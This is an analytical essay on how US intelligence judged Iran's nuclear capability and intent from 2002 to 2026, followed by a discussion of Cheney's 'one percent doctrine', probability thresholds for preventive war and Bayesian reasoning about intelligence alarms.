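In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, a dissident group, revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran had declared neither. As Treverton notes, its agreement with the IAEA required it to disclose a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrived. But in June 2003 the IAEA found that Iran had failed to report nuclear material and the sites where it stored and processed that material. By November 2004 the agency had a full list of breaches, which it called a "pattern of concealment".

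Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany in October 2003 to suspend enrichment and accept more intrusive inspections. A month later the IAEA reported that it had no evidence linking Iran's hidden nuclear work to a weapons programme. But in 2005 the American intelligence agencies cited nearly two decades of secret enrichment work and concluded that Iran sought nuclear weapons, despite its denials.

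Concealment is some evidence of intent, since a state that wants a bomb will usually hide its work. But a state might also hide a plant because it fears sabotage or wants the option of a bomb without having decided to build one. Analysts could not tell from Iran's record of concealment which of these reasons applied.

### How the agencies changed their minds

The National Intelligence Council decided in late 2006 to update its work on Iran, which had resumed enrichment that January. Members of Congress who feared that the Bush administration was preparing for war with Iran used that year's defence authorisation act to demand a comprehensive estimate.

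In early June 2007 Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council, received a draft that essentially repeated the 2005 judgments and needed only the agency heads' approval. But a years-long effort to collect more intelligence on Iran had begun to produce significant new information, and nobody yet knew whether it was reliable. The team stopped and went back over its work, which annoyed people who had expected the estimate sooner.

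The analysts worried especially that Iran had planted the information, since a state with a secret weapons programme would gain a great deal by persuading the United States that it had stopped. They checked the new reports against the old ones and then reviewed their earlier conclusions. They added an annex of alternative hypotheses about what the information might mean for Iran's intentions and capabilities, and Fingar had a separate staff review the draft. The estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, later said he had spent several afternoons demanding that two of the officials responsible prove their case, and that they had done so.

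The agencies also stated that they did not assume Iran meant to acquire nuclear weapons. Squassoni (2007), in *Understanding the NIE*, contrasted this with the 2002 estimate on Iraq, in which analysts had assumed intent and interpreted Iraq's capabilities to fit that assumption. She saw the Iran estimate partly as a backlash against that mistake.

In the first key judgment of the 2007 estimate, US intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program", and with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran "at a minimum is keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons". They attributed the halt mainly to international scrutiny and pressure after Iran's secret work was exposed. They had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007, and they did not know whether it currently intended to build a bomb.

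A footnote limited the headline further by defining "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponisation and secret work on uranium, excluding "Iran's declared civil work related to uranium conversion and enrichment". The UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran over its enrichment in December 2006, so the headline left out the activity that most worried other governments.

### An unplanned release

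The agency heads approved the estimate on 27 November 2007, after first deciding to keep it secret. They put the halt in the opening sentence because it was the most important change since 2005, and new rules required analysts to draw attention to changes. They expected their readers to be senior officials who knew the subject.

That weekend President Bush decided to publish the key judgments, which came out on 3 December. The 2005 conclusion was already public, and Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, expected Congress to accuse the administration of withholding the reversal. Vice President Cheney thought the text would leak anyway. Fingar also recalled a more principled reason, which was that the United States had for years used its intelligence to persuade other governments to act against Iran and owed them a correction.

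Hadley felt he could not rewrite the text for a wider audience, because Congress would compare the versions and suspect manipulation. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory", and Bush later wrote that European, Russian and Chinese interest in new sanctions had faded. The agencies had credited international pressure with stopping the weapons programme, and publishing their finding reduced that pressure.

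### Why the date did not change

A nuclear bomb requires fissile material and a working weapon design, and producing the material is the bigger obstacle. Squassoni reported that specialists generally assumed a state could finish a weapon within six months of obtaining the material. Work continued at Iran's declared plants, which could in time produce the material or give Iranian engineers the skills to produce it at a secret site. Iran installed many more centrifuges at Natanz in 2007, although the agencies thought it still had significant trouble running them.

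Suppose a state needs six years to produce enough material and two years to complete a design, and can do both at once. It can postpone work on the design for the first four years and still have a bomb at the end of the sixth. Iran's halt could similarly be real without delaying the earliest date it could have a weapon.

| Question | May 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| What has Iran decided? | Determined to develop nuclear weapons (high confidence) | Halted its weapons programme in 2003 (high); keeping the option open (moderate to high) |
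| When could it succeed? | Weapon unlikely before the early to mid 2010s (moderate) | Probably enough highly enriched uranium between 2010 and 2015 (moderate) |
| What is the earliest date for enough material? | End of the decade, with faster progress than so far | Late 2009, but very unlikely (moderate) |

Newspapers focused on the change in the first row. The other two rows mattered more to a government considering force, because they indicated how long it could wait before acting. A president who accepted the new estimate had more reason to think that pressure could work, and had about as much time to try it as before.

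Treverton criticises the agencies for not explaining in the key judgments that access to fissile material would determine how soon Iran could build a weapon. Hadley later suggested showing policymakers a pie chart of everything they needed to know about a country, with each slice sized by its importance. In Iran's case, the slice for enrichment would have been larger than the one for weaponisation.

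### Objections to the halt

Critics said the narrow definition made the finding misleading. John Bolton, Bush's former ambassador to the UN, asked why the halt was in the first sentence if it was not the most important point. Others complained that the agencies had ignored Iran's ballistic missiles, which these critics thought made sense only with nuclear warheads. Bush wondered whether analysts had tried so hard not to repeat the Iraq mistake that they had underestimated Iran.

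A more troubling objection was that the agencies had taken about four years to learn of the halt. They might take as long to learn that Iran had restarted, and the council was not sure it would notice quickly. If Iran could finish a weapon within six months of obtaining the material, a four-year delay would make intelligence about its decisions useless as a warning. Any warning would have to come from inspectors' measurements of its uranium.

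Critics also pointed out that Iran could reverse the halt. The agencies agreed and wrote that even a political decision to abandon nuclear weapons would be "inherently reversible". They could not say whether Iran had already set a deadline for restarting.

These objections limited what the finding meant but did not show that it was false. Senior intelligence officials reaffirmed it repeatedly through early 2012, and Treverton writes that new information and fresh reviews of the old information tended to confirm it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than an outside check, because the agencies were largely reviewing their own work. But outside evidence also supports the finding. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. It found that some activities continued after that, but it found no credible sign of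 any after 2009.

In 2018 Israeli agents removed an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The documents showed that in 2003 officials were shutting down the organised weapons project but planning to keep its scientists and continue some of its research. This fits both halves of the 2007 judgment, including the one most readers overlooked.

### Judging a rival by capability alone

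Israel objected to the estimate regardless of its details. Ehud Barak, then its defence minister, said within days of the release that Iran had apparently paused its weapons programme in 2003 but had since resumed it. A few years later he warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which its nuclear plants would be too well protected for an Israeli attack to stop the programme. His deadline for an attack was therefore the same whether or not Iran had decided to build a bomb.

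This is a form of worst-case analysis, in which the planner estimates what the rival could do and assumes that it will do it. There are good reasons for this approach. Satellites and inspectors can observe an enrichment plant, but a secret decision may be known only to a few people whom spies can hardly reach. A leader can also change his mind overnight, whereas a plant takes years to build. And a small country that a few bombs could destroy has little room for error.

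The chance that a rival builds a bomb in a given period is the chance that it becomes able to, multiplied by the chance that it would then decide to. If a planner puts these at 80 percent and 10 percent, the chance of a bomb is 8 percent. A worst-case planner treats the decision as certain and prepares as if the chance were 80 percent. That may be prudent for defensive measures, but it is harder to justify when the response is to start a war, because the war would have victims of its own.

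A state also cannot apply the method consistently. Squassoni cites Japan as a country with all the ingredients of a bomb but no intention to build one. Libya wanted a bomb but had little capability until the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan helped it. Israel does not plan to bomb Japan, so its method must involve a prior judgment about which countries are hostile. That judgment has a strong basis in Iran's case, since Iranian leaders have called for Israel's destruction for decades and have armed militias that attack it. But hostility to Israel does not show that Iran has decided to build a bomb. If Iran expects an attack whatever it decides, it has less reason to decide against building a bomb.

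### The strikes of June 2025

Iran's nuclear program was far more capable by 2025 than in 2007. Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, but President Trump withdrew in 2018 and Iran then exceeded the limits step by step. According to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the strikes. Weapons designers usually want about 90 percent, but reaching 60 percent takes nearly all the enrichment work needed to get there. By the IAEA's yardstick, the stockpile was enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

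The American estimate of Iran's intent had changed much less. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons.

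Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, that in recent months it had taken steps to turn the uranium into weapons, and that it could have a bomb within a year or even a few months. He also cited Iran's growing production of ballistic missiles. The United States joined on 22 June, striking the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Trump said that Iran had been very close to a bomb. Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative* recounts that he dismissed Gabbard's assessment as "wrong". Gabbard then appeared to retreat, saying that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to.

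Her two statements are compatible, since the first was about Iran's decision and the second about its capability. Most of the dispute can be understood in the same way, with Israel and Trump emphasising how little time Iran would need to build a weapon and the agencies emphasising that it had not decided to build one. The exception was Netanyahu's claim about steps towards a weapon, in which he offered new evidence of intent, but Israel did not publish enough of that evidence for outsiders to test it. The New York Times reported on 19 June, after the Israeli attack had begun, that the American agencies still believed Iran had not decided to build a bomb.

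### How far the strikes set Iran back

Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Within 24 hours of the American attack, the Pentagon's DIA had preliminarily estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by less than six months. According to press accounts of the leaked assessment, the bombs had sealed the entrances to two of the sites without collapsing the underground buildings, and Iran had moved much of its enriched uranium beforehand. The DIA had low confidence in the assessment and had not coordinated it with the other agencies.

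CIA director John Ratcliffe replied that a historically reliable source had provided new intelligence. He said several key facilities had been destroyed and Iran would need years to rebuild them. Gabbard agreed, and the head of Israel's armed forces also said Iran had been set back by years.

Both estimates could be right. Iran might need years to rebuild three large sites, but it would not need all three to make a bomb. It already had uranium enriched to 60 percent and could try to enrich it to weapons grade at a small secret plant. Some Israeli officials believed that it had such plants. Officials who argued over how far they had set back "the programme" were repeating the confusion of 2007, when the public read that Iran had stopped its programme even though enrichment, the most important part, was continuing.

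Press secretary Karoline Leavitt called the DIA's view "flat-out wrong", and the FBI began investigating the leak. The White House said it would share less intelligence with Congress, and it publicised Israeli assessments that supported its own account. A month earlier, Gabbard had fired two senior officials of the National Intelligence Council after the council contradicted Trump about Venezuelan gangs. Nobody has shown that these actions changed an estimate on Iran, but analysts had reason to be careful about contradicting the president.

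### The case for war in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched surprise air strikes across Iran, and Israel killed Khamenei at the start of the war. American and Israeli officials described the attack as preemptive self-defence. They argued that diplomacy had failed to contain Iran's nuclear programme and its missiles, which Israel regarded as threats to its existence. Israeli leaders also cited Iran's long record of calling for Israel's destruction and supporting armed groups around it.

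The American government gave several accounts of the immediate danger. Leavitt wrote that Trump had "strong and compelling evidence", drawn from many sources, of a coming Iranian first strike. Jacobson (2026) reports in *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats* that Leavitt also said the decision belonged to the president, because the constitution gives him that power and voters had entrusted him with it. If the evidence was as she described, the attack would meet the usual definition of preemption, but the government has not published that evidence. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said there was no credible evidence of an imminent threat.

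Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Israel was going to attack Iran and that Iran would then retaliate against American bases. By his account, the United States struck first to protect its troops from a war that was coming anyway. But the Iranian attack Rubio expected would have been a response to an Israeli one, and the United States could have tried to stop its ally. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the White House believed Israel was determined to act alone. Trump denied that Israel had pushed him into war and said he might have forced Israel's hand.

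The argument from missiles could be made without predicting an Iranian first strike. Ratcliffe told senators that Iran had been rebuilding its ballistic missile force at an "alarming" rate since June 2025. According to Al-Monitor's *Gabbard* (2026), he said it was doing so faster than the United States could make interceptors to protect some 40,000 troops in the region. If that was correct, each month of waiting left the troops more exposed. This is a serious case for acting early, but the case is for prevention, because it shows that an Iranian attack would have done more damage later, not that one was about to happen.

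### Kent's resignation and Gabbard's testimony

Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned on 17 March. He said that "Iran posed no imminent threat to our nation" and that the United States had gone to war because of pressure from Israel and its American lobby (Kim, 2026, *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat*). Trump replied that Iran had been a "tremendous threat" and that he had always thought Kent weak on security. Johnson said that he had received all the briefings, that Iran was very close to a nuclear capability, and that waiting would have led to mass American casualties.

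Kent's job gave him access to much of the intelligence on Iranian threats, and he gave up a senior post to say what he did. But he was not a neutral witness. Just Security reports that as Gabbard's chief of staff in 2025, he had pressed analysts to rewrite the assessment on Venezuela so that nobody could use it against her or Trump. He also offered no documents, and his claim about Israeli pressure concerned the president's motives, not Iran's plans.

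The agencies gave their own position the next day, when Gabbard presented their annual threat assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) contains her prepared remarks, in which she wrote that the June 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that there had been "no efforts since then to try to rebuild their enrichment capability". The agencies were still watching for signs of whether Iran's leaders would authorise a nuclear weapons programme.

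Gabbard did not read this passage aloud. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she testified that before the war Iran had been "trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure" and was still refusing inspectors access to key sites. Warner asked why the two versions differed. Defense One (2026) reports that she said she had skipped some parts because "time was running long", and that he accused her of leaving out the parts that contradicted the president.

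Lack of time is at best a partial explanation, because Gabbard replaced the passage with a sentence that gave a different impression. Both versions could be true, since Iran could have been clearing rubble and repairing other parts of its nuclear infrastructure without rebuilding its capacity to enrich. She also told the senators that Iran had "maintained intention" to restore enrichment. But when Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, questioned her, she confirmed the written version. Zeale reports that she answered "Yes" when he asked whether the agencies assessed that the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme, and agreed that he had correctly quoted her statement that there had been no effort to rebuild it.

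The written testimony is hard to reconcile with an imminent nuclear threat. A state that had lost its known enrichment plants, and had not started to replace them, would have needed a secret plant or some other route to finish a standard nuclear weapon. But the testimony does not rule out a nuclear danger, because Iran still had its enriched uranium, and Ratcliffe said that during the talks before the war it had no plan to give the material up.

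Ossoff then asked whether the agencies had assessed that Iran posed an "imminent nuclear threat". Gabbard answered that only the president could determine what was imminent and that this was not the agencies' responsibility. Jacobson asked specialists about her claim. Stephen Marrin, who directs the intelligence analysis programme at James Madison University, said that judging how great and how imminent a threat is was squarely part of the agencies' job. Mark Chandler of Coastal Carolina University said that the agencies have a "duty to warn", although a president may ignore them.

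Gabbard was right that a president decides whether a danger justifies war. But imminence also depends on whether Iran was preparing an attack and how soon it could carry one out, which are questions intelligence agencies exist to answer. By treating imminence as wholly the president's decision, she avoided saying whether the agencies agreed with him.

### Whether force changes the intent it is meant to stop

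An attack on nuclear sites reduces a rival's capability, at least for a while, but may also change what the rival wants. The New York Times reported on 19 June 2025 that senior American intelligence officials expected Iran's leaders to move towards a bomb if the United States attacked Fordow or Israel killed Khamenei. The United States attacked Fordow three days later, and Israel killed Khamenei in February 2026.

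In the earlier example, suppose an attack cuts the chance that the rival becomes able to build a bomb from 80 percent to 40 percent, but raises the chance that it would then choose to build one from 10 percent to 30 percent. The overall chance of a bomb rises from 8 percent to 12 percent. An attack that halves the first chance lowers the overall chance only if it less than doubles the second. Supporters of an attack can answer that the delay has value of its own, because the rival's government may fall or agree to a settlement in the meantime.

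Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor seems to have strengthened Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear programme lacked direction before the raid, and that Saddam Hussein began a secret and much more determined effort afterwards. Intelligence agencies underestimated that effort in 1990.

Iran in 2003 may be an example of the opposite. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, noted that Iran became more cautious just as American forces occupied Afghanistan and overthrew Saddam in neighboring Iraq, and he thought Iran's leaders might well have decided they had to show restraint. The 2007 estimate gave more weight to the exposure of the secret sites, and the timing fits either explanation. In both, though, Iran faced a threat it could still avoid. The agencies thought in 2007 that pressure might prolong the halt if Iran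 could also gain security and prestige in other ways. A government that has already been attacked has less to gain from restraint, though it may still fear another attack.

The latest reported estimate supports the earlier warning. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* cites a New York Times report that American agencies believe the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, is more interested than his father was in acquiring a nuclear weapon. International Business Times' *U.S. Intelligence Believed Iran's Former Supreme Leader Opposed Nuclear Weapons* (2026) adds that Mojtaba has never publicly endorsed one.

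This does not prove that the war changed anyone's mind. Mojtaba Khamenei may have favoured a bomb for years, in which case the war mattered because it put him in power. The agencies also reportedly found greater interest in a bomb, not a decision to build one. If the written testimony was right, Iran did not try to restore enrichment in the eight months after the first strikes, which may mean that the strikes deterred it, that it was unable to rebuild, or that it was waiting. If Iran does build a bomb, that alone could not settle whether it had always meant to, as the war's supporters will probably argue, or was driven to it by the war, as opponents will argue.

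### Iran's uranium after the strikes

The strikes have also made Iran's capability harder to estimate. The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms dates from 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency could not establish the stockpile's size, composition or location as of September 2026. Trump said in April that he did not care about the uranium because it was underground. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) reports that IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in November that the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was, and that Iran now tied the inspectors' return to a wider agreement.

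The IAEA is also worried about an enrichment plant it has never seen. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told member states on 13 November 2026 that it knew neither the plant's exact location nor whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the two countries bombed. Iran has still not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear sites hit in June 2025.

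Large-scale fighting had mostly stopped by November 2026, and Trump called the war "effectively over" militarily. But the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and the two sides had no peace agreement. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said on 11 November that Iran would not send its enriched uranium abroad and denied that any talks were taking place. Ten days later, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that negotiations had stalled over the stockpile.

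In 2007 the agencies could accept that they might be slow to detect a decision to build a bomb, partly because inspectors were watching the declared plants where Iran was learning to enrich uranium. By late 2026 they reportedly believed that Iran's leader was more interested in a bomb, and inspectors could no longer say where the uranium was. Iran may have lost the means to use it, or may have a secret plant ready to enrich it further. A government that judges by capability alone would have to assume that the secret plant exists.

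## How likely a threat must be: the one percent doctrine

With better intelligence about Iran's missing uranium, other governments could estimate the probability of an Iranian bomb more accurately, but they would still have to decide how high a probability justifies an attack. That depends on how much harm the threat and the attack would each do. The best-known answer is one percent, which the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney.

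### The briefing on Pakistani scientists

Suskind told the story in his book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet briefed Cheney and national security adviser Condoleezza Rice. The CIA had learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Kandahar a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. According to an excerpt published by Time, Cheney called this a "low-probability, high-impact event" that needed a new kind of response.

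He then proposed one. If there was a one percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, he said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that the question was not about "finding a preponderance of evidence", the standard of proof in an ordinary American civil suit. Suskind told The American Prospect that the rule guided American policy for years and made "mere suspicion" enough to use American power.

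Suskind did not attend the meeting. He told Beckerman, of the Columbia Journalism Review, that his sources were anonymous and that he had more than one for each key quotation, but some of them may have heard the words from people who were there. Commonweal's reviewer saw no indication that he had interviewed Bush or Cheney, and thought he had relied almost exclusively on Tenet and other CIA sources. Barton Gellman of The Washington Post, quoted in The Week's *The One Percent Doctrine*, wrote that the point of view of retired intelligence professionals "dominates this book". Many of these professionals resented the White House for blaming the CIA over Iraq.

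A year later, Tenet published his own account, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007), in which Bush also attends the briefing and Cheney asks whether al-Qaeda already has a nuclear weapon. A senior CIA analyst replies that it probably does not, "But I can't assure you they don't." Cheney then says that if there is a one percent chance, "you have to pursue it as if it were true".

This version commits the government to much less, because pursuing a lead can mean only investigating it. Tenet was convinced that Cheney did not mean to ignore contrary evidence or to apply the rule to every threat. Tenet's memoir is good evidence that Cheney said something about one percent, but neither it nor Suskind's book establishes Cheney's exact words. If Tenet was also one of Suskind's main sources, the two books do not independently confirm each other.

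The government's next steps fit Tenet's version better. Bush sent him to Pakistan the following day to ask President Pervez Musharraf for a tougher investigation and an inventory of Pakistan's nuclear material. One of the scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, eventually confessed that he had given al-Qaeda a rough, hand-drawn bomb design. He said he had told bin Laden that the hardest part was getting the fissile material, and that bin Laden had asked, "What if we already have the material?" Tenet believed the CIA had disrupted the scientists' group at an early stage. The one percent chance led to a diplomatic visit and some interrogations, both worthwhile.

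### The case for acting on a small chance

A very large potential loss deserves attention even when its probability is low. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, give the example of an attack that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 500,000 people, which is an average of 5,000 deaths a year. They add that people seem to dread a single disaster more than the same number of deaths that occur separately, which would justify spending even more to prevent it.

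Waiting for proof may also mean waiting too long. The clearest proof that a state can build a nuclear weapon is a nuclear test, but by then attacking that state is far more dangerous. Kenneth Pollack, who argued for invading Iraq, said the choice was between war now, "when the costs may be significant", and war later, when they might be "unimaginable". Past underestimates of weapons programmes gave his argument some support. Stern and Wiener cite a list by the political scientist Peter Feaver of eleven cases, from the Soviet Union in 1949 to Libya in 2003, in which a programme was more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought.

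Environmentalists had long argued similarly. The precautionary principle, which appears in many treaties, holds that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against serious or irreversible harm. In 2002 Bush said that a country that waits for threats to materialise fully will have waited too long. That year the European Union's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said that someone who smells smoke does not wait for the house to burn down. Stern and Wiener observe that the left tends to accept this reasoning about the climate and reject it about war, while the right does the reverse.

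Cass Sunstein, a law professor and the doctrine's most prominent academic critic, accepts part of this case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected harm of a catastrophe. Politicians may also put off precautions without good reason, because the burden is immediate and the benefits may not come until the distant future.

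### The action threshold

A government can work out how likely a threat must be from three quantities. Let L be the loss if the threat matures, q the chance that an attack would prevent it, and C the cost of attacking. If the threat is real with probability p, an attack prevents a loss of p × q × L on average. It is worth its cost only when

p × q × L > C

Dividing both sides by q × L gives the action threshold, the lowest probability at which attacking costs less, on average, than not attacking:

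p* = C / (q × L)

Suppose the loss would be 100, and an attack would cost 10 and have a 50 percent chance of working. The threshold is then 10 / (0.5 × 100), or 20 percent. For the threshold to fall to 1 percent at the same cost and chance of success, the loss would have to be 2,000, or 200 times the cost of the attack.

| Loss (L) | Cost of attack (C) | Chance it works (q) | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
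| 100 | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| 100 | 10 | 20% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 50% | 1% |

One percent can therefore be the right threshold for some threats but not for all, since the threshold changes with each of the three quantities. John Yoo, a law professor who had served in Bush's Justice Department, proposed that international law should judge preventive attacks by weighing much the same quantities. He was defending preventive war, but his test would also forbid some preventive wars.

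The threshold depends heavily on whose losses the government counts. Suppose that invading Iraq had an even chance of preventing the attack that kills 500,000 people. Stern and Wiener report that by 2005 the war had killed nearly 2,000 American troops. An independent count put Iraqi civilian deaths at about 24,000, while a survey of Iraqi households suggested 100,000 or more.

| Deaths counted as the cost of war | Threshold |
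|---|---|
| American troops only | 0.8% |
| American troops and 24,000 Iraqi civilians | About 10% |
| American troops and 100,000 Iraqi civilians | About 41% |

This calculation leaves out money, wounded people and the Iraqis whom Saddam would have killed had he stayed in power. One group of economists estimated that he would have killed 10,000 to 20,000 a year. But the calculation shows how a government could arrive at a one percent threshold with correct arithmetic, by giving no weight to the deaths of foreigners.

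### Acting at one percent and treating it as certain

Suskind's version of the doctrine contains two different rules. The first allows a government to act on a 1 percent chance because the loss would be enormous. The second allows it to treat that chance as a certainty, which discards information it needs to choose a response.

Suppose again that the loss would be 2,000, and that the government can either attack or use inspections and sanctions. Inspections and sanctions are cheaper but less likely to work.

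| Response | Chance it works | Cost | Average net gain at 1% | Average net gain if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and sanctions | 30% | 2 | 4 | 598 |
| Attack | 50% | 10 | 0 | 990 |

At a probability of 1 percent, inspections and sanctions are the better choice, and an attack only breaks even. If the government treats the threat as certain, the attack looks far better. An attack becomes the better choice only above 2 percent, but a government that rounds every probability up to 100 percent cannot tell whether the probability is that high.

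Because of the same error, the doctrine cannot be used to compare threats. It treats a rival with a 1 percent chance of building a bomb the same as one with a 40 percent chance. Tenet's trip to Pakistan required so little that it would have made sense at odds well below one percent, and justifying it did not require assuming that al-Qaeda had a bomb.

### How much an alarm proves

These calculations require an estimate of the threat's probability. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows why an alarming report may prove less than it seems to.

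Suppose 5 percent of suspected states have a secret weapons programme. Analysts look for an indicator, such as a certain kind of purchase, that appears in 80 percent of states with programmes and 10 percent of innocent states. Out of 1,000 suspected states, 50 have programmes, and 40 of these show the indicator. Of the 950 innocent states, 95 also show it. A state that shows the indicator therefore has a 40 in 135 chance of having a programme, or about 30 percent.

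If only 1 percent of the states have programmes, the same indicator appears in 8 guilty states and 99 innocent ones, so the chance that any one of them is guilty is about 7 percent. A government with a threshold of 20 percent would attack in the first case but not in the second, although its analysts had found the same thing in both. Much of the argument over a piece of intelligence may be about this starting probability, known as the prior.

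With a threshold of 1 percent, the analysts' findings make no difference to the decision in the first example. Of the 1,000 states, 865 do not show the indicator, but 10 of those have programmes anyway. Each of the 865 therefore has a 1.2 percent chance of being guilty, so the government would attack all 1,000 states, 950 of them innocent. If Cheney did say that the matter was not about analysis, he accurately described what happens when the threshold is so low that no likely finding can change the decision.

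The rate of false alarms also matters, and the CIA raised it after September 11. According to an interview in Washington Monthly's *The CIA Since the Turn of the Century* (2026), Tenet asked every foreign intelligence service, friendly or not, for information on threats. His analysts knew that between 50 and 99 percent of the information they received was worthless, but it all went to the Oval Office unfiltered. If the indicator in the first example appeared in 40 percent of innocent states instead of 10 percent, the chance that an alarm indicated a real programme would be less than 10 percent.

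Analysts may also have personal reasons to warn of threats. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, argued that Israel encouraged bleak forecasts by punishing people for the intelligence failure before the 1973 war. An analyst who correctly predicts disaster becomes a hero, but if the disaster doesn't happen, everyone is relieved and soon forgets who predicted it.

### Waiting for more evidence

Even when a threat is likely enough to meet a government's threshold for using force, the government may still do better to wait. When regulators do not know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that they buy an "option" to prevent it later. The idea comes from finance, where an investor can pay a small sum for the right to buy something later. A government can likewise pay for inspectors, spies or forces stationed nearby to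 keep the choice open while it learns more.

In the earlier example, the threatened loss is 100, an attack costs 10 and works half the time, and the estimated probability of the threat is now 30 percent. Attacking at once yields an average gain of 5. The government may instead be able to wait for a second, independent indicator that is as reliable as the first. This indicator has a 31 percent chance of appearing. If it appears, the estimate rises to about 77 percent and the government attacks. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 9 percent and the government holds back. Waiting yields an average gain of 8.9, mostly because the government avoids many needless attacks.

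Waiting loses this advantage if the opportunity to attack is likely to disappear. In this example, the government should attack at once if there is more than about a 44 percent chance that it will be unable to do so later. It should also attack at once if the rival is fortifying so quickly that a later attack would work only 30 percent of the time instead of 50. Ehud Barak used this reasoning when he warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity". The argument is sound if the deadline is real, but the deadline is itself an intelligence estimate, and the officials who most want to attack have a reason to set it early.

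The advantage also depends on the second indicator being independent of the first. A second report from the same source adds no evidence, as the Curveball case showed. A war is also as irreversible as a nuclear explosion, so the argument about irreversible harm applies to using force as well as to waiting.

In early 2003 the United States had an option of this kind in Iraq. Inspectors were already checking the intelligence there, and the intelligence agencies thought a nuclear bomb was probably years away. Waiting a few more months would probably have done little harm compared with the war.

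### Sunstein, Waldron and the replies

Sunstein's main objection is that precautions also harm people. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he asks governments to count the losses from taking precautions as well as those from doing nothing. According to City Journal's review, he rejects the one percent doctrine partly because a long war against terrorism may inflame people and create more terrorists.

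He argues more generally, in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every course of action, including inaction. If Bush had considered invading Pakistan to stop its scientists from helping al-Qaeda, the doctrine would also have required him to treat as certain a 1 percent chance that the chaos would let extremists seize a Pakistani warhead. It would then have ruled out both invading and staying out.

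The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reviewing Sunstein's book in the London Review of Books in 2008, applied the objection to Iraq. To avert the chance that Saddam would give weapons to terrorists, the United States had caused tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths and a civil war. The occupation had also left it unable to use force elsewhere, even against a more serious threat.

Governments often seem to underestimate the cost of war, so defenders of the doctrine can't easily dismiss Iraq as one administration's mistake. Stern and Wiener concede that a low probability of Iraqi weapons could have justified an invasion if it had been as cheap and safe as its supporters predicted. But Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, predicted in February 2003 that the war would last between six days and six months, and by June 2005 he was saying that the insurgency might last twelve years. The economist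 William Nordhaus, who estimated before the invasion that it could cost from about $100 billion to nearly $2 trillion over a decade, warned that advance estimates of the cost of wars are usually too low. If the true cost is twice the forecast, the probability threshold should be twice as high.

Waldron also objected that the doctrine gives a government no way to set priorities. He described how American officials came to suspect that al-Qaeda was hiding messages in digital photographs. Soldiers filled Grand Central Station at various times in 2003 because of such suspicions, he said, which came to almost nothing. He compared the security agencies to the mathematician John Nash, who during his mental illness saw hidden threats everywhere and had no means of ranking them. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* similarly argues that American defence spending takes resources away from more probable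 dangers.

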